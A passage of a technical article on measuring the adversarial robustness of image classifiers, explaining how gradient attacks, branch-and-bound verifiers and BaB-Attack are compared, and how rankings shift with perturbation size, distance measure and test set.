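n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose a model has 1,000 breakable images. Gradient attacks break each of 900 with a probability of 99% and never break the other 100. Two such attacks would each break about 891 images, with about 882 in common. The formula gives 891 × 891 / 882, or about 900, so it misses the other 100. The two sets of broken images overlap this much because the same images are easy for both attacks.

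The classifier with a denoising front end was an extreme case, because transferred adversarial examples fooled it on most of the images that had survived AutoAttack's gradient attacks. An error that large is unlikely in the 17-attack test, where most of the models are ordinary adversarially trained ones, but the agreement doesn't rule out a smaller number of hidden weaknesses.

### How a verifier proves robustness

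A verifier computes an upper bound on the margin loss across all permitted changes in the ball. The image has no adversarial example if this bound is below zero, but it may still be robust if the bound is above zero, because the bound may be too loose.

Many verifiers rely on the two states of the ReLU, a common type of neuron. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, whose maximum is easy to find exactly.

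Take a network with one colour value that may change by δ, up to 2 in either direction. It has two neurons:

a = ReLU(δ + 2)

b = ReLU(δ − 1)

margin loss = −0.2 − 0.4a + 2b.

At δ = 0, the loss is −1 and rises towards the left. PGD therefore moves to δ = −2, where the loss is −0.2, and gets stuck there. It misses the adversarial example at δ = 2, where the loss is 0.2.

A verifier starts with the range of each neuron. Here a lies between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed −0.2 − 0 + 2 = 1.8. This limit doesn't show whether an attack can succeed, so branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, one with b off (δ ≤ 1) and one with b on (δ ≥ 1), and computes a new limit for each. The table shows the limits for this radius and a slightly smaller one.

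| Part of the ball | Limit at radius 1.8 | Limit at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| b off | −0.28 | −0.2 |
| b on | −0.12 | 0.2 |

At a radius of 1.8, both cases have limits below zero, which proves that the image is robust. At a radius of 2, only the case with b on remains. Neuron a is on everywhere in that case, so the loss is linear and the limit of 0.2 is its true maximum, which means the verifier has found the adversarial example that PGD missed.

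Better limits reduce the number of splits. A straight line between b's values at the two ends of its range never lies below b. Replacing b with this line gives a limit of −0.12 for the whole ball at radius 1.8, so no split is needed. In a large network, the errors from many such lines add up, and the verifier has to split repeatedly. With 100 undecided neurons there are about 10³⁰ combinations of states, though the verifier can drop any branch as soon as its limit falls below zero.

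*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that the method works for any network, not just ReLU networks, as long as there is a suitable way to compute the limits.

### Adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, turned branch and bound into an attack, BaB-Attack. They looked for images on which strong attacks failed and a leading verifier couldn't prove the network robust. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who attacked the CrossMax defence.)

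The strong attacks were AutoAttack and two targeted forms of PGD, one of them with ODI starts. Each form of PGD used 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 images left unresolved on six small networks. Models A and B classify MNIST digits, and the others classify CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Proved robust | After strong attacks | After BaB-Attack | Unresolved images | Broken by BaB-Attack |
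|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.71 | 82.18 | 81.98 | 47 | 20 |
| B | 67.46 | 73.62 | 73.30 | 616 | 32 |
| C | 47.48 | 48.99 | 48.96 | 151 | 3 |
| D | 49.65 | 52.30 | 52.29 | 265 | 1 |
| E | 44.35 | 53.49 | 53.43 | 914 | 6 |
| F | 9.00 | 21.07 | 20.81 | 1,207 | 26 |

The 88 images show that half a million PGD steps can miss an adversarial example on a network with only about 50,000 to 215,000 weights. Other searches in the space of images did little better. A longer run of Square Attack broke seven of the 3,200, and AutoAttack's more compute-intensive setting broke two.

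The new successes lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.32 points per model, similar to the gains from the 17-attack sequence. The remaining uncertainty is far larger. Model F's true robust accuracy could be from 9.00% to 20.81%, and model E's from 44.35% to 53.43%. These ranges may be wide because the attacks, the proofs, or both are too weak. On two other networks, trained to be easy to verify, only one image was unresolved.

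BaB-Attack searches the tree of on/off choices from both ends. From the top, it fixes eight neurons at a time, computes a limit for each of the 256 combinations, and prioritises those whose limits leave the most room for an adversarial example. From the bottom, it starts with near misses, altered images that almost fool the model. It keeps the neuron states that the near misses share and searches over the rest with an exact solver.

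The near misses mattered most. On model B, the search from the top broke only six images by itself, but 31 when combined with the search from the bottom. A³ learns its starting directions from successes on other images, whereas BaB-Attack learns from failed attempts on the same image.

This search is too slow to run on a whole test set. Successful searches took between half a minute and three minutes on average, and Zhang and colleagues allowed up to an hour per image. They recommend it only for images that faster attacks can't break, on models small enough for a verifier to handle.

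### How large a network can a verifier handle?

In 2026, verifiers can determine whether a permitted change would cause a misclassification for most test images on some seven-layer convolutional networks, if the networks were trained to make verification easier. There is no single size limit, because the difficulty also depends on how the network was trained and on what changes to the image are permitted.

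*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's contest between verifiers. The largest network in it was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the 18 tasks for VGG16 allow changes to just one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. A task's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any verifier solved it. Most of the other image classifiers were much smaller, including residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and vision transformers with at most 76,000.

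Ladner and colleagues report results on 10,000 images for each of six networks trained for verification. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, the contest's winner, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the unresolved images to the proved ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy each model could have. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Unresolved | Highest possible |
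|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

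At 8/255, the proofs leave an uncertainty of less than 1.4 points. At 2/255, the two networks' ranges overlap, so the proofs can't show which network is more robust. A verifier would need almost 35 days of computation to attempt the 2,994 unresolved images across all six networks one after another.

Networks with useful proofs are also less accurate. At 8/255, the better of these CIFAR-10 networks has a proved robust accuracy of 35.49%. The highest-ranked adversarially trained model has a measured robust accuracy of 71.00% after 17 attacks, but no useful proof. Its true robust accuracy would be as low as the smaller network's proved figure only if half of the images that survived those attacks could still be broken.

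The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results, so rounding can change the label of an image very close to the decision boundary. The contest now checks each reported adversarial example by running the network in a fixed software environment.

Checking a claim of robustness is harder because there is no example to run, so the 2026 contest included 60 SoundnessBench tasks, some of which contain planted adversarial examples. One entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved after sampling the network's outputs, a method its developer calls unsound.

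### Other perturbation sizes

Even an exact robust accuracy at 8/255 would not show how the model behaves at 4/255 or 12/255. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places across these sizes. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences changed rank by at least two places.

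Some shifts in the models' ranking are inevitable. When the permitted change to an image is close to zero, the ranking follows clean accuracy, and when it is very large, all the models score near zero and small differences decide their order. Each test also used only 1,000 images, so closely matched models could swap places by chance.

Other reversals are too large for that explanation. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one leading ℓ∞ defence had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for a defence trained on three distances at once, but the second defence overtook the first at larger radii. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found that only one pair of defences swapped places beyond the usual radius, on ImageNet. The standard ℓ∞ ranking therefore seems a better guide than the standard ℓ2 ranking to how defences compare at larger radii.

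They propose a ranking that doesn't depend on one radius. For each image, they take the largest change that any defence in the pool can withstand, as measured by their planned ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. Together these distances form a "defence frontier", and each model's score is

DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defence frontier).

The two defences that were 12 points apart at the usual ℓ2 radius are less than one point apart on the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), where the multi-distance defence scores 60.4% and the other 59.5%. But the index is also biased, because it gives equal weight to every perturbation size up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, even if an evaluator cares only about small perturbations.

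### Other distances

A defence can be robust under one distance but not under another. The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of six of the CIFAR-10 defences under AutoAttack at the usual radii (12 for ℓ1).

| Defence | Distance used in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 66.5 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
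| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |
| C16 | ℓ0 (number of changed pixels) | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

An ℓ1 radius of 12 lets an attacker change twelve colour values, or four whole pixels, by up to their full range. C6 has the best ℓ∞ score of all 20 defences by DOI, yet it classifies fewer than one image in ten correctly when an attacker can make this kind of change.

C10 and C11 are the clearest comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper. The one trained under ℓ∞ is 13.5 points better under ℓ∞ and 37.8 points worse under ℓ1. Training on several distances at once avoids the worst failures but does much worse under ℓ∞, as with C9.

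Not every model specialises so strongly. Three ImageNet defences were among the top four under all four distances, including ℓ0.

A proof, too, is specific to a distance measure. An ℓ∞ proof at 8/255 doesn't cover a single pixel turning from black to white. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts branch and bound to changes in a few pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so the verifier tries to prove whole groups of sets safe and splits only those it can't prove safe.

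With five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. These were small classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and proofs of robustness to few-pixel changes are still far from practical for the larger models on the leaderboards.

### A million images from the web

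A test set can also be unrepresentative. Xie and colleagues collected a million captioned images from the web to test ImageNet defences. They removed broken links and icons, then filtered out unusual images using a statistic that describes how each image relates to its neighbours in the representation of another model, CLIP.

The images had no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured *relative robustness*, the share of images for which the attack can't change the model's original prediction. An image can count as robust under this measure even if that prediction was wrong, so relative robustness is never lower than ordinary robust accuracy for the same model, attack and test set.

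Under PMA, the five leading ImageNet models had a relative robustness above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on the web images. They also ranked in a different order on the two sets.

The number of images doesn't explain the fall. For a figure near 17%, a random sample of 5,000 would have a standard error of only about half a percentage point. The detailed table of results may come from a sample of that size. All but one of its 45 percentages are multiples of 0.02, as they would be for 5,000 images but not for a million. The results plotted in the main text differ slightly and may come from the full set.

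The kind of image is a much more likely cause. An ImageNet model has to assign one of a thousand classes even to a picture that contains none of them, and several classes may then score almost equally. A small change can easily switch the label from one poor guess to another. For example, suppose a quarter of the web images clearly showed an ImageNet object, and under attack the model kept 60% of its labels on those images but only 3% on the rest. Its relative robustness would be about 17%, even though it was as robust as before on the images it was built to classify.

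Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two datasets. They also tested CLIP, which matches images to captions instead of fixed classes, and PMA was again the strongest attack. That supports their ranking of the attacks but doesn't show how much of the 40-point fall is a real loss of robustness. Labelling a few thousand of the web images, and measuring ordinary robust accuracy on those that contain an ImageNet class, would distinguish a real loss from an effect of the mismatch.

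The choice of attack also mattered more on the web images. There, plain PGD with cross-entropy overestimated relative robustness by 3.3 to 12.1 points compared with PMA. On the ImageNet test set, it gave the same five models robust accuracies 1.9 to 8.9 points higher than PMA did. An attack that looks adequate on a standard test set can therefore be noticeably weaker on other images.
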